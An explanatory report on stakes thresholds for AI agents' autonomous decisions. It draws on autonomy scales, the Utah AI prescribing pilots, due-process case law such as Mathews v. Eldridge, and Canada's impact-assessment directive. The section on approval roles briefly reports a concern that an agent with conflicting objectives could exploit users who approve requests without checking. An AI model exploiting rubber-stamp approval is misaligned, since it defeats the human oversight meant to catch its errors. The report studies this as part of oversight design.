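# Stakes thresholds for autonomous decisions by AI systems

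## What it means to let an AI system decide alone

A stakes threshold is a limit on what an AI system may decide without a person. The system decides and acts on anything below the limit, and a person must approve or make any decision above it. Offices have long used similar limits, with a clerk signing for small sums and a manager for large ones. They matter for AI because many systems are now agents, which are programs built around an AI model that can use tools. An agent can send a payment or issue a prescription instead of only producing text about one. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026), a proposal for verifiable agent identities, gives a simple example in which a user named Alice lets an agent trade up to $50,000 between two set times, after which the permission expires.

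In a hypothetical example, a retailer's AI agent decides 10,000 refund claims a month. Most claims are for less than $100 and a few are for more than $5,000. The agent gets 2% of the claims wrong, or about 200 a month, sometimes refusing a customer who should get the money and sometimes paying one who should not. Nobody knows in advance which decisions will be wrong. A clerk can review a claim for $15, so reviewing every claim would cost $150,000 a month.

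### The basic terms

Decision authority is the power to make a decision that takes effect without anyone else's approval. If a clerk must approve each payment the refund agent recommends before any money moves, the agent has no decision authority, even if the clerk always agrees. The agent does have decision authority if the money goes out as soon as it finishes, even if a clerk reads the file the next morning.

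Stakes are the size of the loss if a decision is wrong, counted for everyone it affects. For refunds, the amount of the claim is a decent but imperfect stand-in, since wrongly refusing an $80 refund can also cost a customer an overdraft fee. Stakes don't include the chance of error, so a $6,000 claim has high stakes even if the agent almost never gets such claims wrong. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a framework from Google DeepMind, likewise lists a task's criticality (roughly, how severe the consequences of failure are) separately from its uncertainty.

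The threshold is the level of stakes above which the AI system may not decide alone. If the threshold is zero, every claim goes to a clerk, and if there is no threshold, the system settles every claim alone.

Reversibility is how far, how fast and at what cost people can undo a wrong decision and its effects. Tomašev and colleagues classify executing a trade, deleting a database and sending an external email as irreversible, and drafting an email or flagging a database entry as reversible. Safin and Balta (2026), in *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI*, add that reversibility is a property of the action and does not depend on who authorises it. A manager's approval of a refund does not make the money easier to recover. Reversibility does depend on the setting. A coding agent's changes to a version-controlled program are easy to roll back, while an agent's control commands to a chemical plant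 are not. For refunds, it also depends on the direction of the mistake, since the retailer can pay a wrongly refused customer next week but may never recover money that it paid out wrongly.

Most of what agents do now seems easy to undo. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, had Claude classify nearly a million tool calls (single uses of a tool by an agent) from its customers' traffic. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that only 0.8% of them appeared irreversible. Nearly half of the calls were in software engineering, so the average is a poor guide for a retailer or a hospital. It also covers only individual calls, and a series of reversible steps can still end in harm.

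This report often refers to two safeguards, prior review and appeal. Prior review is a person's check of a decision before it takes effect. An appeal is a challenge that an affected person brings afterwards, in whatever legal form. Prior review adds expense and delay to every case it covers, including the 98% that were right, but it can stop an error before it does harm. An appeal adds expense and delay only when somebody objects, but it works only if the affected person notices the error and contests it while the loss can still be repaired. Errors that benefit the affected person, such as a mistaken refund, are therefore unlikely to be appealed. An organisation can also review its own decisions after they take effect, as when a doctor reads through yesterday's prescriptions. This differs from prior review because the decision has already taken effect, and from an appeal because no affected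 person has to complain.

### From advice to action

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) provides the most widely used scale for the steps between a tool that advises and a system that acts alone. It defines an agent's autonomy as the extent to which its design lets it operate without the user's involvement, and it names each level after the role left to the user. The table lists the five roles, and its last column applies each one to the refund desk.

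| User's role | What the agent does | Control the user has | At the refund desk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator | Helps on request and leaves planning and judgement calls to the user | Invokes or approves every action | A clerk decides the claim and has the agent summarise the purchase history |
| Collaborator | Plans and works alongside the user | Can edit the agent's work or take it over at any point | The agent checks delivery records while the clerk writes to the customer |
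| Consultant | Plans and does most of the work, consulting the user on expertise and preferences | Can give feedback and request changes, but may have no way to take over | The agent works up the claim and asks how to read an ambiguous warranty |
| Approver | Does the whole task, stopping when stuck or before consequential actions | Approves or rejects, and can specify beforehand what needs approval | The agent pays or refuses small claims and holds large ones for a clerk |
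| Observer | Plans and executes everything | Activity logs and an emergency off-switch | The agent settles every claim |

A stakes threshold puts one agent at two places on this scale. The clerk is an approver for claims above the limit and roughly an observer for claims below it, though definitions of an observer differ. Feng and colleagues give the observer no control except the off-switch, so a clerk at a refund desk run that way could stop one bad payment only by stopping all of them. Safin and Balta, who adapt the scale to public administration, let the observer intervene. Their example is a supervisor who reviews the exceptions flagged by automated compliance checks. Their approver is an official who must sign off before the agent writes a finished case file to the record.

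In a Utah pilot, a person moves between these roles. Nolla Health, a health-care company, has permission to let its AI system issue first prescriptions for acne. *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (ASCO AI in Oncology, 2026) reports that a physician approves each prescription for the first 100 patients before it goes out. For the next 500 patients, the system issues prescriptions alone and a physician reviews them daily afterward. The last stage has weekly checks of a sample. As the physician's involvement shrinks, the stakes stay low and roughly constant because the system can choose only from preapproved topical treatments and does not cover severe acne.

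Requiring a user's approval provides less protection than it seems to. Feng and colleagues worry that users at this level will disengage and approve requests without checking them, and that an agent whose objectives conflict with the user's could exploit this habit. They also point out that if an agent fails at a dangerous task alone but succeeds once a user clicks "approve", its risks are close to those of an agent that needs no approval. The agent also has to recognise which actions are consequential, which they leave as an open problem. This is easier at a refund desk, where every claim comes with an amount.

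Companies set quite different rules for when an agent must ask before acting. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reviewed the public documentation of 30 prominent agents as it stood at the end of 2025. Some coding agents required confirmation before editing files or running commands. Some browser agents required it only for high-risk steps such as logging in and paying. Perplexity's Comet browser carried out instructions without any approval step.

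The scale defines the "user" as whoever sets the agent to work, which at the refund desk means the retailer's staff. It leaves out the customer, who bears much of the loss from a wrong refusal, and this gap matters for stakes thresholds. The user may also be another AI agent, so an "approver" on this scale need not be a person, whereas prior review always means a check by a person.

### Permission and capability

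Feng and colleagues argue that which of the five roles a user has does not depend on how capable the model is. They describe one agent working at all five levels with the same model, tools and request (a report on the economic impact of generative AI in the United States). A very capable agent can be told to consult its user before each action, and a weak one can run unattended if its task is narrow enough.

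Not everyone uses the word "autonomy" this way. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026), a survey of how researchers evaluate agents, treats it as a system's capacity to operate without external guidance, which can be measured. Both usages are reasonable, but a high score on a test of that capacity indicates only that the refund agent could handle a $5,000 claim by itself. The retailer still has to decide whether to let it.

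Zheng, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Separating Capability from Permission*, turn the distinction into a procedure for ExxonMobil, their employer. They start from human organisations, where a person may be fully able to do a job and still need approval before doing it. Reviewers first grade what a system can do, from C1 to C5. The grade caps the autonomy the company may give the system, from A1 ("hands on", where a person triggers every task) to A5 ("mind off", where people set only the policies). The reviewers then ask whether the risk is acceptable, and choose a lower level if it is not. If the risk is too high even at A1, the company should not deploy the system in that form.

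The most important step on their scale is from A2, where the system advises, to A3, where it acts. Somebody can still reject a bad recommendation at A2, but a mistake at A3 is something the system has done, so protection has to come from human approval, reversibility or some other way of limiting the damage.

ExxonMobil keeps two systems one level below what they could technically do. One finds and repairs gaps in drilling data. It can pursue the whole goal by itself (C4) but runs under supervision (A3), because a badly judged repair can corrupt other data downstream. The other helps engineers in oil and gas fields, who review about 20,000 unstructured reports a year. It could act (C3) but only advises (A2), because nobody can undo a wrong choice of equipment size once the equipment is down the well. These examples show that a firm can allow a system less autonomy than it is capable of and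 explain why, but it would take a comparison of outcomes at different levels to show whether the chosen levels are right.

Permission and capability are separate but related choices. Under the ExxonMobil procedure, capability sets an upper limit on permission. Safin and Balta link the two more closely, arguing that the less a person is around to correct errors, the more the designer has to confine the system to actions the model can handle reliably. On their account, an agent that only reads new legislation and posts briefings can run nearly alone, but one that writes to official records mostly cannot, at least for now.

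There is also evidence of the opposite gap, where people allow agents less autonomy than the agents can handle. Anthropic found that the very longest stretches of uninterrupted work by Claude Code, its coding agent, grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 between October 2025 and January 2026. The growth was smooth and did not jump when new models came out, as one would expect if habit and trust were limiting autonomy along with capability. Anthropic calls this gap an overhang. Its existence does not necessarily mean that anyone should close it, since in the oil-field case, keeping the system's autonomy below its capability is the safety measure.

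### Who sets the limit

Several bodies can set a threshold for the same system, as they have done publicly in Utah. The state legislature created an Office of AI Policy in 2024 and empowered it to relax a state rule for one company for a limited time. According to the office's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the statute requires each agreement to specify scope limits, safeguards and reporting. The head of the agency that regulates the field must also sign. The company may propose safety benchmarks but does not set them. As a rule of thumb, the worse the harm from a wrong answer and the harder it is to undo, the less willing the office is to test the use at all. Every prescribing pilot so far excludes controlled substances.

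Utah's first pilot lets a company called Doctronic use AI to renew existing prescriptions. About three months in, the Utah Office of AI Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* page recorded no reports of serious safety incidents, and a licensed practitioner still had to authorise every request. In April 2026 the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) nonetheless recommended suspending the programme immediately. The board objected that the state had gone ahead without consulting it, and warned that patients who keep refilling without an assessment may stay on outdated treatment for months or years. The dispute is partly about who gets a say, but the two sides also seem to assess stakes differently. The office rates the risk in individual cases where the system and the clinicians disagreed, while the board is concerned about a long run of refills, each of which may look fine on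 its own. The office now describes the board's criticism as a useful part of the arrangement, and a working group from the board meets with it regularly.

State permission may not be enough either. Sara Gerke, a law professor at the University of Illinois, told ASCO AI in Oncology that a state can waive its own requirements but not federal ones, and that the acne system may count as a medical device under federal law.

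Where the law allows, the deploying firm decides whether an AI system may act alone, as ExxonMobil does, or leaves that choice to its customers. HubSpot, which sells software for building business agents, requires approval of actions by default but lets its customers change the setting. Staufer and colleagues note that agents that start automatically can run in the background without approval.

Individual users also set limits, and they tend to loosen them with experience. New users of Claude Code let it run with no manual approval in roughly 20% of sessions, and by their 750th session the figure is above 40%. Experienced users also interrupt it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for newer users. Anthropic, which sells the product, takes this as a sign that people move from approving each step to watching and stepping in. It argues that requiring approval of every action would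 add friction without necessarily adding safety, though it concedes that software is unusually easy to check and that experienced users may be attempting harder tasks. The argument may well be right for programmers, who can test the output and who bear many of the consequences themselves. It applies less well to the refund desk, where the customer neither chooses the threshold nor sees the agent at work.

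### What a threshold depends on

Whoever sets it, a sensible limit for the retailer depends on the stakes of each claim and on the error rate, which is the share of all decisions that are wrong, whether or not anyone challenges them. It also depends on how much prior review would help. Review costs $15 a case and makes the customer wait, and its benefit depends on the catch rate, the share of wrong decisions that the reviewer notices and corrects. Review adds less when the recovery share is high, meaning that later correction can recover much of the loss from a wrong decision. The recovery share depends on reversibility and on appeal uptake, the share of decisions that people challenge, because the retailer will not repair a mistake it never hears about. Any of these quantities can differ between an $80 claim and a $6,000 one. The agent's 2% error rate is an average over all its claims, most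 of which are small, so it may not hold for large ones.

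## How courts fit the procedure to what is at stake

Courts and public agencies have long faced a version of the retailer's problem. A full hearing before every decision would be slow and expensive, but without hearings, officials would never find many of their mistakes. Judges have therefore had to decide how much procedure each kind of decision requires, and whether it must come before the decision takes effect or can come after. Their rulings are a good guide to what makes a decision need more care, but not to how far anyone should trust an AI system, because a human official decides in nearly all of these cases.

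### Stopping benefits before a hearing

The US Constitution bars the government from taking a person's life, liberty or property without "due process of law", which usually means at least notice and a chance to respond. The US Supreme Court's *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970) decided whether that chance must come before a city stops someone's welfare payments. In New York City, a caseworker who doubted that a recipient was still eligible discussed it with them, then asked a supervisor to agree. The recipient had seven days to request review by a higher official and could send a written statement, but not speak to that official in person. If the official agreed with the caseworker, payments stopped at once. The recipient could then ask for a full hearing and, if they won, receive all the missed payments.

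The Court ruled that the city had to offer a hearing before ending benefits. People who qualify for welfare have little else to live on, so a mistaken termination takes away their food and rent money until it is corrected. New York did not meet its own deadlines for the later hearing (ten working days, plus twelve for a decision), so people could go months without money, and back pay could not undo the harm of those months. Destitution also makes it harder to contest the decision, because people have to spend their time and attention on getting through each day.

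The earlier hearing did not have to be a trial. Recipients had to be able to speak, question the witnesses against them and bring a lawyer, though the city did not have to supply one. An official who had taken no part in the original decision had to give them reasons, but did not have to write a full opinion.

The city argued that most people accept a termination without challenge, so it would be cheaper to hold hearings only for those who complained, and only after their payments had stopped. The Court accepted that earlier hearings would cost more and that the city would probably never recover what it paid to ineligible people in the meantime, since they would have no money to repay it. Mistakes in both directions were therefore hard to undo, and the Court judged the recipient's loss to be worse. Justice Black objected in dissent that the government would have to keep paying money it did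 not owe, and that no one could tell from the Court's reasoning "what tomorrow's balance will be".

The Court also recognised cases in which officials may act first and hold the hearing later, such as when they seize food that is unfit to eat. In those cases, waiting would cause the irreparable harm. The same can be true when an AI agent freezes a bank card after signs of theft, so high stakes do not always favour prior review.

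Six years later the Court reached the opposite result for disability insurance, which Social Security pays to people who can no longer work. A state agency had sent a recipient named Eldridge a questionnaire, obtained reports from his doctor and a psychiatric consultant, and told him by letter that it thought his disability had ended. Eldridge disputed this in writing, but the agency stopped his benefits. He sued for a hearing before the cut-off instead of using the agency's appeal process. Writing for the Court, Justice Powell (1976), in *Mathews v. Eldridge*, set out three factors that judges should generally consider:

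1. The private interest that the official action will affect.
2. The risk that the existing procedure will wrongly take that interest away, and the probable value of extra or different safeguards.
3. The government's interest, including the money and administrative effort that those safeguards would require.

These factors are close to the quantities that matter at the refund desk: the stakes, the error rate, the share of errors an extra check would catch, and the cost of that check. The second factor covers both the error rate and the catch rate because an agency that makes many mistakes should do something about them, but a hearing is a poor remedy if it would not catch them.

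Both programmes gave back pay to anyone who eventually won, but the two cases differed in other ways, including the recipients' need. A worker can have savings, a pension or a spouse's wages and still receive disability insurance, and Powell reasoned that families who fell below subsistence could get other public aid. He conceded that the hardship could still be significant, because more than a year passed between the cut-off and a decision after a hearing.

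The evidence also differed. Welfare decisions often depended on whether officials believed the recipient, which is hard to judge from written submissions, and many recipients could not write effectively. Disability decisions depended mostly on reports from doctors, who can write effectively and attach X-rays and test results. The agency already sent people its tentative conclusion and a summary of the evidence, let their representatives see the file, and invited a reply. Powell therefore expected a hearing to improve accuracy much less than it would in welfare cases.

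Powell counted the cost of the extra hearings and of the benefits that the government would pay to ineligible people while they waited for a hearing. Almost everyone would ask for one, since payments would continue until it was held. He added that because a welfare budget is limited, money spent protecting undeserving claimants may leave less for deserving ones.

The two sides disagreed about how often the agency was wrong. Eldridge's supporters pointed out that 58.6% of people who appealed after an unsuccessful reconsideration won. The government preferred a reversal rate of 3.3% of all terminations, which left out reversals at the reconsideration stage, where the typical wait was only two months. Including those raised the rate to 12.2%. None of these figures is the error rate, because the first covers only people who kept appealing and the other two treat every unchallenged termination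 as correct. Claimants could also submit new evidence on appeal, so a reversal did not prove that the first decision was wrong on the evidence then available. Powell considered the figures relevant but not decisive.

He also held that procedure should suit "the generality of cases, not the rare exceptions". A stakes threshold likewise applies one rule to a whole class of decisions. This makes it easy to apply, but some of the people affected will have much more to lose than is typical.

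### Money limits in the English courts

English civil courts sort cases partly by how much money is claimed. Under the Ministry of Justice's published rules, each defended claim goes to one of four tracks, and the higher tracks allow longer trials and more evidence. A judge may decide the case on any track, so the money limits affect how much procedure a case gets but not whether a person decides it. British Columbia's online tribunal also has a money limit for small claims.

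| Track | Normal limit on value | Other normal conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Small claims | £10,000 | Lower limits for injury and housing repair claims |
| Fast | £25,000 | A trial of one day at most, with oral evidence from one expert per side in each of up to two fields |
| Intermediate | £100,000 | A trial of three days at most, two experts per side giving oral evidence, and no more than three parties |
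| Multi-track | None | Takes whatever does not fit the other three |

Some types of claim have lower limits. A claim for pain and suffering after a road accident leaves the small claims track above £5,000, or above £1,000 if the injured person was, for example, a cyclist or a pedestrian. For most other injuries the limit is £1,500. A tenant's claim for a court order to make repairs leaves the track if the work would cost more than £1,000. A claim for £1,200 of repairs to a damp flat therefore normally goes to a higher track than a £9,000 dispute over a faulty machine.

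The money limits do not apply to some claims. Claims about harassment or unlawful eviction by a landlord can never be small claims. Claims about asbestos disease or child abuse, and most claims of deliberate wrongdoing by the police, go to the multi-track whatever the sum. Health, a home and protection from abuse evidently matter more than the compensation a court would award for them.

The track also affects whether someone can afford a lawyer. The Ministry of Justice's *Part 27* limits the legal costs recoverable on the small claims track, so a winner with a lawyer may still have to pay most of the bill. On the fast track, a solicitor can claim fixed amounts for preparing the case and appearing at trial, according to the housing charity Shelter's *Legal costs in small claims track fast track and multi track*. A low small claims limit for repair cases therefore gives more tenants a realistic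 chance of having a lawyer against a landlord who probably already has one.

Judges can depart from the normal track. They consider the complexity of the facts and law, the importance of the claim to people outside the case, and the circumstances of the parties, among other things. When valuing a claim, they count only the amount in dispute, so if a customer claims £12,000 and the seller admits owing £8,000, the value is £4,000. They can also move a case to another track later, though for the intermediate track this takes exceptional reasons once the judge has given directions.

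A retailer could copy much of this approach. It might let its agent settle ordinary claims up to $1,000, set a much lower limit for a wheelchair or a child's car seat, and send every claim that mentions an injury to a clerk. Complexity needs a separate rule because it makes errors more likely, while the amount claimed affects how large an error could be.

### Possible punishment and standards of proof

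Criminal courts measure stakes largely by the possible punishment. A US defendant normally has the right to a jury, but Lawson, Ferguson and Montero note in *Oh Lord, Please Don't Let Me Be Misunderstood!* that for more than a century this right has not covered petty crimes. In *Baldwin v. New York* (1970), the Supreme Court held that the right covers offences punishable by more than six months in prison.

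A defendant too poor to hire a lawyer always gets one at public expense when the charge is a felony. For lesser offences, the Supreme Court held in *Scott v. Illinois* (1979) that the state must provide a lawyer only if the judge imposes a jail sentence. A judge who tries a poor defendant without a lawyer, when the defendant hasn't waived the right to one, therefore gives up the option of jail before hearing any evidence. Limiting the worst possible outcome makes a simpler process acceptable, so it is a useful alternative to adding procedure. Utah's acne pilot applies the same idea by restricting the AI system to preapproved topical treatments.

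Courts can also demand stronger evidence before they make a more damaging decision. In an ordinary US lawsuit over money, the claimant only has to show that their account is more likely true than not. In *Addington v. Texas* (1979), the Supreme Court required "clear and convincing" evidence, a higher standard, before a state could confine someone to a mental hospital indefinitely. In *Santosky v. Kramer* (1982), it applied the three *Mathews* factors, stressed that the loss was irrevocable, and required the same standard before a state could permanently end a parent's rights over a child. A criminal conviction requires proof beyond a reasonable doubt.

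A higher standard of proof prevents some wrongful convictions but causes some wrongful acquittals, so it makes sense only if wrongful convictions are worse. When both mistakes are terrible, the case for a higher standard is weaker. The House of Lords, then the highest British court, made this point in *Re B* (2008), a case about taking children into care. It kept the ordinary civil standard despite the gravity of the decision, because a mistake either way could break up a family or leave a child in danger.

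An organisation could use a standard of proof alongside a stakes threshold. The refund agent might need to be only slightly more than 50% confident before refusing a $30 claim, but nearly certain before accusing a customer of fraud. A clerk would take any case where the agent's confidence fell short. This works only if the agent's stated confidence reliably indicates how often it is right.

### Acting before the facts are known

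Courts deal with reversibility most directly when they must act before they know who is right. Suppose a company asks a judge to stop a former employee from publishing its secret recipe. The trial is a year away, and the recipe will be worthless if the employee publishes it before then. The judge can issue an interim injunction, a temporary order that lasts until the trial, but the order will harm the employee if the company turns out to be wrong.

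English judges follow the steps in *American Cyanamid v Ethicon* (1975) when deciding whether to grant an injunction before trial. They first check that there is a serious question to try, then consider whether money could compensate the claimant for harm suffered before the trial. If it could, and the defendant could pay, they normally refuse the injunction. If it could not, they consider whether money could compensate the defendant for a mistaken injunction. When neither side's loss is easy to repair, they weigh the wider consequences and, if these are evenly balanced, tend to leave things as they are.

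An applicant must usually give an undertaking in damages, a promise to compensate the other side if the court later decides it should not have granted the order. The undertaking raises the recovery share, but only if the applicant has the money. Requiring one could also shut out poor claimants, so in *Allen v Jambo Holdings* (1980) the Court of Appeal refused to let a claimant's poverty block an order by itself. In the United States, federal judges normally require the applicant to put up security. The applicant must also prove that irreparable harm is likely, not merely possible, as the Supreme Court confirmed in *Winter v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (2008).

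Courts also have to decide whether a judgment should take effect while it is being appealed. In England, an appeal does not by itself suspend the decision, so the losing party has to ask for a stay, an order that puts it on hold. *Nken v. Holder* (2009) sets out what US federal courts consider, chiefly whether the appeal is likely to succeed and whether the applicant will suffer irreparable harm without a stay. In that case, the Supreme Court held that deportation is not automatically irreparable harm, because people can continue their appeals from abroad and return if they win. The Court relied on the government's assurance that officials helped successful appellants to come back.

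In 2012 the government's lawyers wrote to the Court to correct this, saying they were no longer confident that the process for bringing people back had worked as consistently as their brief had implied. For three years, the leading case on stays had relied partly on a remedy that was less dependable than the judges believed. Anyone who lets an AI system act alone because "we can always fix it later" makes a similar assumption, and should check how often mistakes do get fixed.

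### Dignity and equality

Jerry Mashaw, a law professor at Yale, objected to the *Mathews* factors almost as soon as they appeared. In *The Supreme Court's Due Process Calculus for Administrative Adjudication*, he argued that the Court had concentrated on technique and neglected the question of what due process is supposed to protect. He developed the argument in a 1985 book, *Due Process in the Administrative State*, which Ronald Cass (1986) reviewed under the same title.

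Mashaw reads *Mathews* as requiring judges to minimise the total harm from errors, which depends on how many errors a procedure produces and how much harm each one does. He objected that this calculation needs an enormous amount of information, which legislatures are often better placed than courts to collect. Judges who take the calculation seriously may therefore defer to whatever procedure the legislature chose.

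Mashaw's deeper complaint was that accuracy matters partly because it serves other needs. People need decisions they can understand and predict so that they can plan their lives, and they need the state to treat them as equals and not subject them to an official's whim. A procedure can fail to meet these needs even when it gets the answer right. For example, two refund agents might each get 2% of claims wrong, at the same average cost, but one gives reasons and lets the customer reply before it refuses a claim, while the other just refuses. Or one agent's errors might fall mostly on customers who write poor English. In both cases the two agents would be equal in an error-cost calculation, but not under Mashaw's approach.

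Cass replied that appealing to dignity does not remove the need for balancing, because one person's claim to respect can conflict with another's and there is no agreed way to weigh them. Majority rule is one way of treating citizens as equals, so a judge who overrides a legislature's chosen procedure to protect dignity also denies citizens some respect. Mashaw had admitted that he could offer no algorithm for deciding cases, and Cass concluded that Mashaw's approach gave judges no firmer basis for their decisions than the approaches he had rejected.

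Lawson and colleagues defend *Mathews* differently, saying that its three factors were meant as a shared structure rather than a formula for lawyers and judges arguing about fairness. The government's lawyer proposed the factors as a summary of earlier cases, and a brief filed in support of Eldridge endorsed them. The factors have no common unit, so nobody can add them up to get an answer.

This is a good defence of *Mathews* as a guide for judges, who can argue about dignity within that structure. It helps less in setting a threshold for an AI agent, because the software must be given a number and somebody has to choose the weights the Court left open. Cass is right that dignity has no agreed weight, but an organisation can respect it without assigning one. It can require reasons and a chance to reply for every refusal, however small, and use the calculation only to decide which claims a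 clerk must see. That would not satisfy people who think being judged by a machine is itself undignified.

### When the same sum means more

Even people who accept weighing costs can object that the same amount of money matters more to a poor person. Justice Brennan's dissent in *Mathews* described what happened to Eldridge's family after the benefits stopped. According to the US Supreme Court record he cited, they lost their home to foreclosure and their furniture to repossession, and Eldridge, his wife and their children had to sleep in one bed. Even if back pay had covered every missed cheque, it might not have got the house back.

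Figures in a footnote to the majority opinion suggest that many families faced the same risk. In 1965 disabled workers' families had a median income of $2,836 a year and median holdings of $940 in cash, stocks and bonds. Savings of that size would replace very roughly four months of income, while the appeal took more than a year. The mean holding was $4,862, about five times the median, so a threshold based on the mean would have badly understated the typical family's risk.

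The majority answered that the poorest disabled workers had other protection. About 480,000 of the two million workers on disability insurance also received a separate, means-tested benefit, which the government could not stop without first offering a hearing. This is a reasonable way to direct protection to people in need, but it misses those just above the means test when their income stops. Rebecca Zietlow (1997), in *Giving Substance to Process*, argues more broadly that due process has always included equality and fairness as well as correct procedure.

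A procedure can also become less protective as circumstances change. Jason Parkin (2012), in *Adaptable Due Process*, points out that after the welfare reforms of 1996, more recipients had jobs, so attending a hearing could mean missing work and risking dismissal. Cuts to legal aid made it harder to find a lawyer, and agencies began to end benefits through automated eligibility decisions that recipients found difficult to challenge. Parkin argues that courts may need to weigh the *Mathews* factors again when changes like these make an existing right to a hearing harder to use.

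A retailer usually does not know how poor its customers are, and asking for proof of income would be intrusive. It could instead let customers say that a delay or refusal would cause them hardship, and send those claims to a clerk. Some customers would exaggerate, but that may be tolerable at $15 a review. A larger problem is that review takes time, and waiting hurts poor customers most. The retailer can avoid much of the delay by letting the agent immediately pay any claim below the ordinary limit and having the clerk check only the claims the agent would refuse.

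## Rules that limit automated decisions by their impact

Courts mostly match procedure to stakes one case at a time, after somebody has complained, but several governments now set limits on automated decisions in advance. Canada comes closest to a stakes threshold, because federal departments score the likely impact of each system, and a person must make the final decision if the score is above a set level. The European Union and the United Kingdom separate "significant" decisions from all others. In German administrative law, the limit depends on whether the official has any choice to make.

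### Canada's questionnaire

Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making took effect in 2019. According to the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, it applies to about 97 federal institutions, but not to the Canada Revenue Agency. It doesn't apply to private firms either. It covers any system that makes, or helps an official make, an administrative decision, which is one that can affect someone's legal rights, privileges or interests. Even a program that only summarises an applicant's file for an officer has to comply, but one that applies a plain legal rule, such as a minimum age of 18, does not, because the rule requires no judgement.

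A department has to complete a questionnaire when it starts designing a system and again before putting it into use. According to the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* page, the current version has 65 questions about risk, worth up to 169 points. Questions about data are worth up to 55 points and questions about the decision's impact up to 52. The remaining 62 points cover the project, the system, the algorithm and the type of decision. Another 41 questions, worth up to 77 points, cover what the department has done to reduce the risks. A department that earns at least 80% of those points deducts 15% from its risk score. The final score, as a percentage of 169, determines the system's level.

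The table sets out the four levels. Its requirements follow the draft amendments in the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024).

| | Level I | Level II | Level III | Level IV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 0–25% | 26–50% | 51–75% | 76–100% |
| Typical impact | Little or none, brief and easily reversible | Moderate, short-term and likely reversible | High, possibly ongoing and difficult to reverse | Very high, perpetual and irreversible |
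| Peer review | None | At least one expert | At least one expert | At least two experts |
| Explanation | A public description of how the system works | Also individual reasons for any refusal or regulatory action | As Level II | As Level II |
| Human involvement | The system may decide alone, but people check its quality and can override it | As Level I | A person must make the final decision | As Level III |
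| Approval to operate | Assistant deputy minister | Assistant deputy minister | Deputy head of the department | Treasury Board, a committee of ministers |

The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat amended its *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* in June 2025, and existing systems had until 24 June 2026 to comply, according to The Button Newsletter's *Responsible AI in the Canadian Public Sector*. The 2023 version required no public notice at Level I and no special approval at Levels I and II, and it let departments publish a system's specifications in a journal instead of consulting an expert. The draft amendments ended all three arrangements. They also required departments to record complaints and human overrides, use those records to fix problems, and make sure people can challenge decisions easily and in good time. *Policy Summer Reading List*, from the digital advertising trade body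 IAB Canada, lists human rights monitoring and specific recourse and documentation duties among the main elements of the adopted version. The draft did not move the most important limit, which is between Levels II and III.

A Canadian department assigns one impact level to a whole system, whereas the retailer sends individual claims above a set dollar amount to a clerk. If a federal department ran the refund agent, the agent would probably be rated Level I or II, because most refunds are small and easy to correct. It could then decide the $6,000 claims on its own too.

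### How much reversibility counts

Level IV is described as covering irreversible and perpetual effects, but reversibility and duration are only part of the impact questions used in scoring. A system with all 52 impact points and no others would score 31%, which is Level II. In practice, a system with such severe effects would also score points elsewhere, but the scoring does not guarantee that an irreversible decision goes to a person. A separate rule that sent every serious and irreversible decision to a person, whatever the total score, would fix this.

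The deduction for good risk management can also move a system below the limit. A system with a raw score of 95 points, or 56%, is in Level III. The 15% deduction lowers its score to about 81 points, or 48%, and a person no longer has to make the final decision. This may be reasonable if the department earned its points with measures that prevent or repair errors. But it can also earn some of them by consulting people and keeping records, which do less for someone harmed by a mistake.

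The treatment of uncertainty is harder to defend. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat tells departments to choose the lowest-scoring option when they don't know the answer to a question, although a safety rule should give uncertainty a higher score. A department that has never checked whether it can undo its mistakes could therefore get a lower level than one that has checked and found that it can't.

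Peer reviewers may catch bad answers to the questionnaire. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems* (2025) asks them to check it first and not to continue until the department has dealt with any discrepancies, because the other requirements depend on the resulting level. It also warns that two departments reviewing each other's systems may look biased. But Level I systems get no peer review, so a department that wrongly scores its system as Level I avoids the check most likely to reveal the mistake.

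### Old insurance claims and study permits

Employment and Social Development Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* shows how the points are added up for one system. The department had a backlog of old employment insurance claims whose benefit rates might need recalculating. It used a machine-learning model to predict whether each person's rate would rise, fall or stay the same, so that it could close the claims with no predicted change and send the rest to officers.

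The model scored 27 points. Fourteen came from questions about data, including four for using personal information and four for combining several sources. Another three were for working under intense public scrutiny, three for replacing a human decision, and one because the decision concerned social assistance. Only six came from the questions about how reversible, lasting and harmful the effects would be, because the department chose the mildest answer to all six.

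In the worst case, the model would close the claim of someone who should have received more money. The department estimated a median loss of $300 and an average loss of $900, and rated the economic impact as little to none. It also reported that the model identified unchanged claims with 90% accuracy. But only about 10% of claims needed a change, so a program that labelled every claim "no change" would also have been right about 90% of the time. The accuracy figure is therefore weak evidence that the model would find the underpaid people.

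The model scored 27 points, which put it in Level II, so it could close claims alone after a review by one expert. Employment and Social Development Canada later assessed a similar model for the same programme, which generates about 300,000 recalculations a year. It recorded 30 points but only Level I, with no peer review. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat had changed the questionnaire between the two assessments, and the level depends on the score as a percentage of the maximum. An earlier questionnaire had a maximum of 126 points, which would make a score of 30 equal to 24%, just inside Level I. *AI Governance on the Ground* (Kaye, 2024) describes repeated revisions to the criteria and the scoring. Revising them is sensible, but it can lower a system's level even if the system is no less risky.

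For the later model, the department added random manual checks of claims that the model predicted would not change. Officers also recalculate a claim if the claimant asks about it. The random checks are probably the more useful safeguard, because people who don't know about an underpayment have no reason to ask.

The immigration department, IRCC, lets most of its systems make only part of a decision. IRCC's *Uses of technology across the department* lists several tools that can find an applicant eligible but leave the final decision to an officer. Only two can give some applications final approval without an officer, one for emergency travel from Ukraine and the other for electronic travel authorisations.

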